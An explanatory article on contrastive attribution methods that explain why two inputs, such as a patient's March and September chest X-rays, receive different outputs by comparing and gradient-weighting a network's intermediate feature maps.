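# Explaining why two inputs give different outputs by comparing a network's intermediate feature maps

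## What is being explained when two inputs give different outputs?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into one or more output numbers by computing many intermediate numbers. Feature attribution methods divide an output number among the input's pixels, or among the intermediate numbers, to show which of them mattered. Most of these methods take one input at a time, but a smaller group takes a pair of related inputs and divides up the difference between their outputs. Some methods in this group compare the intermediate numbers for the two inputs and estimate how much each difference changed the output.

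Suppose a hospital runs a network on a patient's chest X-ray in March and on a follow-up in September, and the predicted probability of pneumonia rises from 31% to 71%. The doctor wants to know why the score rose, which is a different question from why the September score is high. An explanation of the September scan alone might point to a scar that was just as visible in March. The scar may push the score up, but on its own it can't explain the rise. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) make the same point about patient monitoring in *Delta-XAI*, where explaining a 50% risk of sepsis by itself leaves out whether the risk fell from 90%, which is good news, or rose from 10%, which is very bad news.

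The question "why pneumonia and not tuberculosis?" compares two outputs for one scan, so it also differs from the doctor's question. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, answered a question of this kind for a photo that a classifier had labelled "sports car". They subtracted the score for "convertible" from the score for "sports car" and looked for the internal units that most influenced the difference. The top unit covered the car's hard roof, which is a sensible answer, but it involves only one, unchanged photo.

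*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that separates these questions. Asking why the network called the photo a sports car rather than a convertible is a "P-contrast", which compares two possible properties of one object. Comparing the scan with its follow-up is a "T-contrast", which compares one object at two times. An "O-contrast" compares two separate objects. In a P-contrast the alternative is hypothetical, since the network never called the photo a convertible. In the other two cases both events happened, so both sets of the network's intermediate numbers exist and we can subtract one from the other.

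### Cutting the network in two

Each layer of a network takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, called activations. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter produces one channel, and the grid of activations in that channel is a feature map. A high value in one cell means that the filter's pattern is present around the corresponding place in the image. For the car, Leino and colleagues used the layer conv4_1 in a classifier named VGG16. This layer has 512 channels, and for an image of 224 by 224 pixels each feature map is a grid of 28 by 28 cells. One step in the map therefore corresponds to 8 pixels in the image, although the patch of image that can affect a cell is much wider than 8 pixels.

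Language models instead compute a set of activations for each token position, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Components called attention heads move information between positions.

A cut at a layer divides the whole network f into two functions, which Leino and colleagues call a slice. The function h turns the input x into activations z = h(x), and g turns those activations into the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). For a pair x₁ and x₂ the output change is then

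g(h(x₂)) − g(h(x₁)) = g(z₂) − g(z₁).

The same g appears in both terms, so any change in the output must come from the activation difference, z₂ − z₁. If two scans differ only in ways that h discards, the output change is zero, however different the scans look to a radiologist.

This only works if everything that reaches g passes through z. Many modern image networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer and add them back in later. A cut at a bypassed layer leaves part of the difference outside z, so the cut has to come after the two streams join. If h is the identity, z is just the pixels, and the same equation describes pixel-space attribution, which assigns shares to pixels instead of activations.

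The size of the output change also depends on which output number is used. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field. The logit is preferable here because the same amount of evidence changes the probability less when the probability is already high. If the pneumonia network has a single yes-or-no output, 31% corresponds to a logit of −0.8 and 71% to a logit of 0.9, so the output change is +1.7. A further rise of 1.7 would take the probability only from 71% to 93%. Kim and colleagues nevertheless explain changes in probability, which is the number clinicians see.

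An attribution is a set of shares of the output change, one for each activation. A share is positive if the activation difference raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Completeness means that the shares add up to the output change. In the X-ray example, feature maps that respond to a new shadow in the left lung might get +2.0 and maps that respond to an old patch, now gone, might get −0.3, for a total of +1.7. Activations have no fixed unit, so an activation difference has to be converted into a share. The usual conversion uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one activation changes slightly.

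Completeness is weaker than it sounds. It fixes the total, and infinitely many ways of dividing up 1.7 have the right total.

### The other input as the baseline

Attribution for a single input also needs something to compare against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the network might respond to. They argue that people assign blame in much the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition they propose a black image, on which the network's scores are near zero. The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(black image), which is roughly f(x), so one can mostly ignore the baseline.

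Attribution against a baseline can miss important features whose values match the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution, because the method multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, which is zero there. An all-zeros baseline causes the same problem in medical records, where a blood sugar of 0 would receive no importance even though it would be fatal.

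The choice of baseline seems to matter quite a lot in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients (the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, which averages the gradient over steps from the baseline to the input) on 500 ImageNet photos with one fixed network. On DiffID, a benchmark score where higher is better, the method got 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a mean-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photo. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score. *FRInGe* (2026) adds that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations, so the choice affects more than the sharpness of the map.

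When two inputs are compared, one serves as the baseline for the other, so there is no need to construct a blank image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists as an advantage of an explicit baseline that "it states the question being asked". With the March scan as the baseline, that question is the one the doctor is asking. Blindness to the baseline colour is also no longer a defect, because a pixel that is identical in March and September correctly gets a share of zero in an explanation of what changed.

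Kim and colleagues warn that explaining each scan separately against a black image and subtracting the two explanations does not work in general, because most attribution methods are not linear. If the method is linear and complete and uses the same baseline both times, they note, the subtracted shares do add up to the output change. But the individual shares can still be misleading. Suppose a toy network outputs x times y, and the two inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 3). The output rises from 1 to 3, and only y has changed. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients splits each product evenly, giving x and y 0.5 each for the first input and 1.5 each for the second. Subtracting gives x and y a share of 1 each. These add up to the correct total of 2, but half of it is assigned to x, which did not change. Using (1, 1) as the baseline for (1, 3) instead gives x a share of 0 and y a share of 2.

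*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) comes closer to comparing a pair of inputs by using a real baseline instead of an artificial one. For microscope slides that contain tumour, it takes the baseline from tumour-free slides, because zero and average baselines proved unsatisfactory. The baseline is still sampled from other slides, so the comparison presumably picks up differences in staining and tissue as well as the tumour.

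Someone comparing two inputs still has to choose the layer and the output number. They also have to choose the pair itself, unless it arises naturally, as with a follow-up scan.

### Where pairs come from

- Repeat measurements of one thing, like the two X-rays. The methods that Kim and colleagues test belong here, and so does *DeltaSHAP*, which explains changes between consecutive predictions for hospital patients. Both work with patient-monitoring records, not scans, so they support the way of posing the question more than any particular result about images.
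- Edits. A person paints out a pacemaker, or changes the background behind a dog, and runs the network again. The experimenter knows exactly which pixels changed, which makes edits a good test of a method.
- Adversarial changes, which are small perturbations that someone has optimised to make the network change its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, show a photo of an ostrich that becomes a "bustard" to the classifier after such an attack. Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting important regions, marks the bird's body both times, so its two maps give little idea of what went wrong.
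- Generated counterfactuals. A counterfactual image is a changed version of an image that the network assigns to another class. Wang and colleagues compute theirs by lowering the logit of the original class and raising that of the target class, while holding the other logits roughly steady and limiting the total change to the pixels.
- Matched prompts, for language models: "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". A natural output number is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Warsaw", followed from one prompt to the other.

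The last example combines two of the contrasts. The output number compares two answers, as with the sports car, and the output change compares two inputs. The ostrich and the bustard could be compared in the same way. Wang and colleagues instead split "why is this one an ostrich while that one is a bustard?" into two questions about single images and generate a counterfactual for each, so they never directly compare the two original images.

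### One network, and positions that match

The equation for the output change uses the same g and h for both inputs, so the network has to stay fixed. If the hospital updated its software in July, the stored scores from March and September come from different functions, and someone needs to run both scans through the same version before trying to explain the difference.

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, treat the more general case, in which the function may change too. They divide the difference in outputs, f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₁), between the changed inputs and the changed function, or "mechanism". They applied this to the earnings of 595 Americans in 1976 and 1982, with a separate linear model for each year, and attributed about 76% of the growth to the mechanism and 24% to the inputs. Years of education received no share because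 nobody's had changed. If f₁ and f₂ are the same, the mechanism's share is zero and the inputs account for the whole change. *Delta-Audit* (2025) covers the reverse situation, explaining how reliance on each input feature changes when a new model replaces an old one.

Positions also have to correspond. Subtraction compares cell 2 of one feature map with cell 2 of the other, whether or not the two cells cover the same part of the body. Suppose a lesion produces an activation of 5 in March and 6 in September, and the patient stood 8 pixels further to the right the second time. One row of the feature map might look like this:

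| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Activation difference | 0 | −5 | +6 | 0 |

If g adds up the cells, the output change is +1, and the shares of −5 and +6 add up to it, so completeness holds. A single lesion got slightly worse, but the map looks as if one lesion healed and a larger one appeared next to it. Checking completeness does not reveal this error. Every rib in the picture produces a similar pair of negative and positive shares. Shifts of less than 8 pixels are even messier, because they spread the change over neighbouring cells.

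It would be wrong to call all of this an artefact. If g gives different cells different weights, then moving the lesion really does change the output, and the shift is part of the explanation. The doctor probably doesn't want to hear about it, however, and the usual remedy is to line up the scans before running the network. (A network that takes both scans together may learn to cope with some misalignment, but then there is no single-scan output to compare.)

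Adversarial changes and most edits keep the two images aligned, since the second image starts as a copy of the first. Two prompts can be misaligned even if they differ only in a country's name. If one name is a single token and the other is two, every later word shifts by one position, and the subtraction compares "is" in one prompt with the end of the name in the other. Matched prompts therefore need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions.

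## What does subtracting two feature maps show?

Once two inputs line up, the simplest comparison is to run both through the network and subtract one set of feature maps from the other. The result shows where the two runs differ and by how much. The subtraction doesn't use gradients or the network's output value.

### Following one pixel through a network

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, used subtraction to study why changing a single pixel sometimes changes the class an image classifier predicts. An evolutionary algorithm finds the pixel by repeatedly proposing positions and colours and keeping the candidates that most reduce the probability of the correct class. The photos came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, so the attack alters one pixel in 1,024. The network was a ResNet, a deep image network with skip connections.

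For each convolutional layer, Vargas and Su subtracted the attacked image's feature maps from the original's and combined the channels into one picture, a "propagation map". If F_k is channel k for the original and F′_k the same channel for the attacked image, the two versions of the map at each position are

maximum over k of (F_k − F′_k), and

(1/n) × sum over k of (F_k − F′_k),

where n is the number of channels. They set the top of the colour scale to the largest value in the layer's original feature maps. A bright cell therefore means that the difference is about as large as the strongest activation from the unaltered photo.

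These formulas keep the sign of each difference, which can hide changes. Suppose three channels go from 2, 0 and 5 to 2, 4 and 3 at some position. The differences (original minus attacked) are 0, −4 and +2. Their maximum is 2, which misses the biggest change, and their mean is only −0.67, because the rise and the fall partly cancel. With absolute values, the maximum would be 4 and the mean would be 2. The paper's abstract mentions absolute differences, so Vargas and Su may have used them in practice.

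In a successful attack, the difference started as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. A difference can also spread to the last layer without changing the network's answer, as happened with some photos when the pixel was moved so that the attack failed. For a photo of a horse, the difference spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, but the network still classified it as a horse, with its confidence down from 99% to 52%. An airplane photo showed a similar spread, while confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. For a photo of a cat, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer.

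The airplane is weaker evidence than it looks that a large internal difference can leave the output almost unchanged, because near 100% even a large change in the logit barely changes the probability. If the "100%" was really 99.99%, the logit fell by 4.6, about as much as for the horse.

The averages are more informative. Of 1,000 attempts, 318 succeeded and 682 failed, and the average difference at each layer did not separate the two groups. Failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly, but otherwise the maps looked much the same. (If the averages kept their signs, cancellation may have hidden a real gap.)

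Location mattered much more. The attack succeeded on 33% of 5,000 photos with the ResNet and 59% with LeNet, a much older and smaller network. Vargas and Su then applied each successful colour change to another pixel of the same photo. It worked 31.3% of the time for the ResNet and 33.1% for LeNet at one of the eight adjacent pixels, but only 3.1% and 4.9% at a random pixel. They conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of image that feeds a unit, rather than an individual pixel. This is plausible, since adjacent pixels share most of their receptive fields, but the test shows only that vulnerable pixels cluster. The test also used only the network's output after each change, not the propagation maps.

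### How quickly differences grow

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean images with attacked versions and with harmlessly edited ones (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). At each layer k, they computed d_k, the squared activation difference averaged over all units, and its growth to the next layer, d_{k+1} / d_k. They used the harmless edits to set an upper bound on normal growth at each step.

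Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound at some step, against 3.6% of harmless edits. On average, the largest step made up 70% of the sum of all the growth ratios, so the difference tends to jump at one step. The 3.6% is low partly because harmless edits were used to set the bound. Flipping an image also changes its pixels greatly, whereas an attack makes a tiny change that has to grow to alter the answer. Random noise is probably the fairest control, but the 3.6% combines all three kinds of edit. Some images from two strong attacks, CW and AutoAttack, stayed within the bound at every step, so checking for unusual growth doesn't reliably detect attacks.

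*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which deals with network traffic instead of images, gives a reason for uneven growth. If δ_l is the activation difference at layer l and W_l the layer's weight matrix, then in a network that sets negative activations to zero,

‖δ_l‖ ≤ σ_max(W_l) × ‖δ_{l−1}‖,

where σ_max is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The paper describes a layer with σ_max above 1 as amplifying the difference, but the formula only sets a ceiling. If a layer multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, σ_max is 3, yet a difference in the other direction shrinks to a tenth. Two differences of the same size can have very different fates.

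Another approach is to count the features each image activates. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to the network ResNet18. In the last group of layers, images from PGD, an attack that takes many small steps, activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. Images from FGSM, which takes a single step, activated 1.02 times as many. The count doesn't show whether the FGSM images activated the same features as the clean images or different ones.

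Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, subtracted LightShed's activations for artworks before and after treatment with Glaze or Nightshade. Artists use these two tools to alter an image almost invisibly, so that image generators trained on it learn the wrong thing. LightShed is a network that detects and removes such alterations. The study used nine artworks in four versions each. The differences were strongest in the second and third layers, mostly in a few channels, and had largely faded by the fourth and fifth. Martin and colleagues treat these difference maps as saliency maps and argue that they explain why the middle layers dominate LightShed's detection. Subtraction alone can't establish this, because a small difference in layer five might affect the output more than a large one in layer three.

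### Distances that predict how similar two images look

Squaring the feature differences and adding them up gives a single distance between two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, used such a distance, LPIPS, to predict how similar two pictures look to people. At each position in a layer, LPIPS scales the list of channel activations to length 1, giving ŷ for one image and ŷ′ for the other. It then computes

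d = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ′)‖²,

where w holds one weight per channel and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. For the classifier VGG there are 1,472 weights.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments. People saw a small patch of an image and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Averaged over six test sets, human consistency was 73.9%. Pixel distance scored 63.2%, and feature distances from three classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% with every weight set to 1. Learning the weights raised the feature scores to about 70%. So feature differences track visible differences better than pixel differences do.

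The weights in LPIPS describe what people notice, so its weighted sum of feature differences is not an attribution of the output change, though it looks much like one. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error in which every weight is zero or positive, so one channel's difference cannot cancel another's. If the doctor swaps the March and September scans, the output change flips from +1.7 to −1.7, but the LPIPS distance stays the same. The distance also stays the same if she asks about tuberculosis instead of pneumonia.

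In *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022) tested distances of this kind on simple handmade pictures. Inverting a black-and-white pattern changes every pixel as much as possible, but many feature maps barely changed because their channels respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark.

Colour had the opposite effect. One picture was white with a red, a green and a blue blob in a corner. The altered version kept the blobs but had a dark green background with yellow stains, which produced strong activations in feature maps that had been almost empty, especially in later layers. When Sjögren and colleagues compared only the average activation of each channel, the VGG-16 version passed one of five colour-stain tests. A position-by-position comparison passed four, but failed all five tests in which part of the picture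 had moved. Every version performed poorly on stains when the activations were scaled to length 1, as LPIPS does.

A classifier may well ignore a green background when it names the object in front. Subtracting the feature maps of two images with different backgrounds would still show differences in many channels, including those in late layers.

### Promotion and suppression

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, asked which way each part of an attack pushes the output. Most of their attacks aim at a chosen target, for example making a classifier label a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog. At the pixel level, they divided the image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the attack's changes from one square at a time and ran the network again. Suppression is the amount by which the true label's logit recovers, and promotion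 is the amount by which the target's logit drops. They classified each square by

r = log₂(promotion / suppression).

The square mainly promotes the target if r is above 1, mainly suppresses the true label if r is below −1, and does both if r is in between. If cleaning the square over the dog's face raises "spaniel" by 2 and lowers "bullfrog" by 0.5, r is −2, so the changes there mainly suppressed "spaniel". Xu and colleagues replace negative effects with a small positive number, so a square that works against the attack appears insignificant instead of getting a negative share.

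Many of the pixel changes in a typical attack were unnecessary. Across 5,000 images, the CW attack on a ResNet changed 268,117 pixel values on average. When Xu and colleagues reran it with changes allowed only in the more influential squares, it changed 21,103 values and still succeeded every time, with nearly the same overall size of change (0.73 against 0.70). Subtracting the original pairs would have shown all 268,117 changes, including the unnecessary ones.

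At the image level, they used class activation maps, which add up the last layer's feature maps, weighted by how much each counts towards a class. When an attack changed the network's output from "badger" to "computer", the region supporting "badger" faded and the region supporting "computer" strengthened. In another attack, which changed "flatworm" to "knot", they restricted the changes to the region that supported "flatworm". The largest change in any square then had to rise from 0.25 to 1.2, presumably because the attack also needed to increase support for "knot" elsewhere.

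Their network-level measure comes closest to subtracting feature maps. For each channel of a 152-layer ResNet, they marked the positions where the activation was in that channel's top 5% across the dataset, then measured how much an attack changed the marked area. The most sensitive channels matched human concepts, such as "lamp" or "beach", better than randomly chosen channels did, particularly in deep layers. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", the lamp channels' response shrank and the sofa channels' response grew.

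The sensitivity measure has no sign, so Xu and colleagues inferred the direction from the concept names, assuming that a lamp channel supports the answer "lamp". That seems reasonable for lamps, but many channels have no clear name.

They also switched channels off to test whether the sensitive ones affect the output, which subtraction alone can't show. Switching off ten sensitive, interpretable channels in the last convolutional layer raised accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 41.7% to 60.1%, while switching off ten random channels gave 40.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. Xu and colleagues call this preliminary, but it suggests that some of the channels that change most also affect the output.

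### What a plain subtraction leaves out

A plain subtraction lacks two pieces of information: whether later layers use a difference, and whether that difference raised or lowered the output. Suppose the pneumonia network's output is a weighted sum of three channels:

| Channel responds to | Activation difference | Weight in the output | Share of the output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A metal marker on the film | +4 | 0 | 0 |
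| The old patch, now gone | −3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Clear tissue in the left lung | −1 | −2 | +2.0 |

The shares add up to the doctor's +1.7. A difference map would be brightest at the metal marker, which had no effect, and faintest at the lung tissue, which caused the rise. Taking absolute values or squares wouldn't help, because the order of brightness would stay the same.

Keeping the sign of the difference wouldn't help either. The activations for the old patch and the clear tissue both fell, but one drop lowered the score and the other raised it. A drop in an activation raises the score if the later layers use that activation as evidence against pneumonia.

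In this example the weights are known. In a deep network, a channel's effect depends on the other activations, so the weights have to be estimated from the network's response to the particular pair of inputs, usually with the gradient.

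## How are activation differences scaled and signed?

The basic rule multiplies the change in each activation by the output's gradient with respect to it, which gives that activation's contribution to the change in output. For example, if an activation rises from 1 to 3, and the output rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in that activation, its contribution is 2 × 2 = 4.

The rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line, or by a flat surface if the function has several inputs. For g, the part of the network after the cut, the expansion gives

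g(z₂) − g(z₁) ≈ Σ (∂g/∂zᵢ) × Δzᵢ,

where i runs over every channel and position, Δzᵢ is the activation difference at unit i, and ∂g/∂zᵢ is the gradient there. Each term in the sum is one unit's share. The approximation leaves out terms that multiply two or more differences together. If g is linear (apart from a constant), there are no such terms and the shares add up exactly to the output change. Otherwise completeness holds only roughly, and usually less well the further apart the two sets of activations are.

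The rule also corrects for activations having no fixed unit. If someone doubled every activation in a channel and halved the next layer's weights on it, the network would compute the same output. The activation difference would double and the gradient would halve, so the share would stay the same, whereas a plain difference map would show the channel twice as brightly.

The calculation is cheap. The network runs once on each input, and a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the gradient for every activation. At the VGG16 layer that Leino and colleagues used, this produces 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408 shares. Swapping the activations one at a time and measuring the output would take 401,408 further runs. (For language models, researchers call the cheap version attribution patching.)

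### Why the rule needs both factors

In an example network with two channels, channel A rises from 1 to 3 at the left of the image, channel B rises from 2 to 7 at the right, and the output is 2A − 0.1B.

| | Left (channel A) | Right (channel B) |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 2 |
| Second input | 3 | 7 |
| Activation difference | +2 | +5 |
| Gradient | +2 | −0.1 |
| Share of the output change | +4 | −0.5 |

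The output rises by 3.5, from 1.8 to 5.3, and the shares add up to that change. The left side accounts for the whole rise, and the change on the right slightly lowered the output, even though a plain difference map weights the right side over the left by 5 to 2.

The gradient alone can be just as misleading. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. They call the gradients, 1.05 and 10, a local attribution because they describe the effect of a tiny change. A global attribution multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from a baseline. Suppose the investor is comparing two plans, and the second puts 1,000 more into x₁ and 10 more into x₂. With the first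 plan as the baseline, the global attributions are +1,050 and +100, so x₁ explains most of the difference in capital even though x₂ has a much larger gradient.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, object to gradient-based maps on similar grounds but reach a different remedy. In their example, a model predicts whether a student passes a language test and relies mainly on the writing score. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passed. The gradient still points to writing, although reading was the real problem. DiffCAM therefore drops the gradient. It averages each channel over all positions to get a list of activations z for the image, subtracts the mean list μ for a group of reference images, and weights the channels by

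w = S⁻¹(z − μ),

where S measures how much the reference images vary among themselves. The final map is the sum of the image's feature maps with these weights.

This works even for networks without a classifier. But the formula doesn't include the output, so a channel the classifier doesn't use can get a large weight, as the metal marker did in the plain subtraction. Multiplying the gradient by the difference already handles the failing student example. That student doesn't differ in writing from an average student who passed, so reading gets all of the attribution.

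### The four combinations of signs

An activation can rise or fall, and its gradient can be positive or negative. For the chest X-rays, the four combinations look like this:

| Activation | Gradient | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Positive | Positive | A shadow appeared, and the network treats shadows as evidence for pneumonia |
| Rose | Negative | Negative | Clear tissue appeared, and the network treats it as evidence against pneumonia |
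| Fell | Positive | Negative | An old patch vanished that had been raising the score |
| Fell | Negative | Positive | Clear tissue vanished that had been lowering the score |

People are most likely to misread the last row. The share is positive, but it comes from something that was visible in March and has since disappeared, so the doctor would find nothing there in the September scan. It makes sense to lay such shares over the March scan instead.

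*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) uses test images built around this kind of case. Each image contains two of three shapes (triangles, squares and disks), and the classifier must identify the missing one. Suppose an editor replaces the disks in one image with squares, and the classifier's answer changes to "no disks". The network might have treated disk activations as evidence against that answer. Those activations are zero in the new image, so an explanation that multiplies the new image's activations by their gradients attributes nothing to the removed disks. The activation difference and the gradient are both negative, so the paired rule gives the disks a positive share.

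Since a channel's effect depends on the other activations, the same channel may count for pneumonia in one patient and against it in another.

### From Grad-CAM to D-GC

The usual way of weighting feature maps by gradients is Grad-CAM, which explains one image at a time. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start with the logit y for a class and compute its gradient with respect to each feature map Fₖ, normally in the last convolutional layer. They chose this layer because its channels respond to high-level things such as object parts but still record where those things are. They then average the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, αₖ, and compute

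Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ αₖFₖ),

where the sum runs over channels and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For VGG16 the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which they enlarge to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM is closely related to the first-order rule. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats each position in the grid as a player in a cooperative game and sets activations at absent positions to zero. A position's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over all orders in which positions could join. Under a first-order approximation, a position adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is its gradient times its activation, summed over channels. Grad-CAM uses the same product but replaces each gradient with the average gradient for its channel.

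So the implicit baseline is a set of all-zero feature maps. There may be no real image that produces such maps, and a black image generally won't, because most layers add constants to their outputs. This makes it hard to say what the input is being compared with.

Running ordinary Grad-CAM on both members of a pair doesn't solve the problem, as the example of the ostrich classified as a "bustard" showed. Selvaraju and colleagues got a similar result with a photo of a dog and a cat that they had altered so that VGG16 classified it as an airliner. The map for "boxer", the dog's breed, still highlighted the dog, although the probability of "boxer" had fallen from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰.

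Eckstein and colleagues replace the zeros with the feature maps of the other image. They start with a real image x_R of one class and use a cycle-GAN, a network trained to translate images between two classes, to generate a counterfactual image x_C of class j. Their paired version of Grad-CAM, called D-GC, computes for each channel

D-GCₖ = (∂yⱼ/∂Fₖ at x_C) × (Fₖ(x_C) − Fₖ(x_R)),

and then combines the channels into one map,

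D-GC = |P Σ D-GCₖ|,

where P enlarges the grid to the size of the image and the bars mean absolute value. The expression inside the bars is the first-order rule. A Taylor expansion around x_C instead of x_R leads to the same product, except that the gradient comes from the counterfactual. In the example with channels A and B, D-GC would give 4 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which is the correct ranking without the minus sign.

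### One gradient per position or one per channel

Grad-CAM's averaging step can erase a change. Suppose a channel has two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1 and activation differences of 2 and −1. Multiplying position by position gives shares of +2 and +1, which add up to the output's actual rise of 3. But the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight and the map shows no change.

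Averaging misses an amount equal to the number of positions times the covariance between gradient and difference across positions. It doesn't change the total if the two are uncorrelated, but there is little reason to expect that when a network's output depends on where things are. Even if the total is right, the shares at individual positions can be wrong.

Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem for single images in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. With one weight per channel, each channel's contribution is proportional to its feature map, so it can't be positive at one position and negative at another if the activations there have the same sign. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations position by position and then adds up the channels.

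How much this matters depends on how the network ends:

- In ResNets and DenseNets, the last step averages each feature map over all positions and then applies a linear layer. The gradient is the same at every position in a channel, so both methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer.
- If the network ends in one fully connected layer without that averaging, each gradient is simply a weight, and HiResCAM's products are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. For a pair, the added constant cancels, and the position-by-position shares sum exactly to the change in the logit. Grad-CAM's generally don't.
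- With several fully connected layers, as in VGG16, neither method has a guarantee.

Eckstein and colleagues present D-GC as an extension of Grad-CAM but write the gradient without an average, so it is unclear whether D-GC averages it. The choice could affect D-GC because they mostly used VGG-style networks with three fully connected layers at the end.

Draelos and Carin measured the difference on photos of 20 kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2012, using two networks that they had modified to end in one fully connected layer. For the modified ResNet, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every object, but that follows from the algebra, not the experiment. In their CT examples, which are closer to the doctor's problem, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung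 abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

Averaging the gradients has some advantages. Cai notes that gradients at single positions can be noisy or close to zero, while feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image, so averaging may remove noise as well as information. Grad-CAM maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better in Draelos and Carin's test, with an overlap score of 31.8 against 29.1 for the ResNet. They argue that this shouldn't count as evidence of a better explanation, because a network may recognise a boat from the water around it, and a map that neatly covers the boat would then show the wrong region. For a pair of inputs, the position-by-position product seems the better default because, unlike averaging, it follows from the Taylor expansion.

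### Which input supplies the gradient

The first-order rule can use the gradient at either input, and the two choices can give different results. For example, the output of a toy network that multiplies x by y rises from 1 at input (1, 1) to 6 at input (2, 3).

| Gradient taken at | Gradient for x and y | Shares of x and y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Second input | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
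| Average of both | 2 and 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

Only the average gives the true change of 5, and it is exact only because this network's gradient changes at a steady rate between the two inputs. In a deep network, the gradient may be close to zero at both ends and large in between, a problem called saturation.

D-GC always takes the gradient at the counterfactual, so its result depends on which image plays that role. If the doctor swaps the March and September scans, all the shares should keep their size and change sign. They do if she keeps taking the gradient at the same scan. But if she follows D-GC and takes it at whichever scan comes second, the toy network's total is +7 in one direction and −3 in the other. The Funke Lab tutorial *Discriminative attribution from Counterfactuals* avoids this choice by using a paired version of integrated gradients.

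### Logit, probability or logit difference

Eckstein and colleagues take the gradient of a probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of a logit. For a network with a single yes-or-no output, the probability's gradient is the logit's gradient times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is about 0.21 at both 31% and 71%. Multiplying it by the logit change of 1.7 gives a total of about 0.36, fairly close to the true rise in probability of 0.40.

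The estimate becomes unreliable when the classifier is nearly certain. If the September score had been 99%, the factor there would be 0.0099, and the shares would add up to 0.05 instead of 0.68. This can affect D-GC because it takes the gradient at the counterfactual, and Eckstein and colleagues keep only counterfactuals that the classifier gives at least 80% probability. With a yes-or-no output, every share shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of positions within one map stays the same.

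With several classes, the ranking can change too. The gradient of one class's probability is then

pⱼ × (gradient of logit j − average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities).

A channel can therefore get a positive share for "pneumonia" only because it lowered the logit for "tuberculosis". That may be what the doctor wants to know, but the map doesn't distinguish this effect from raising the logit for "pneumonia".

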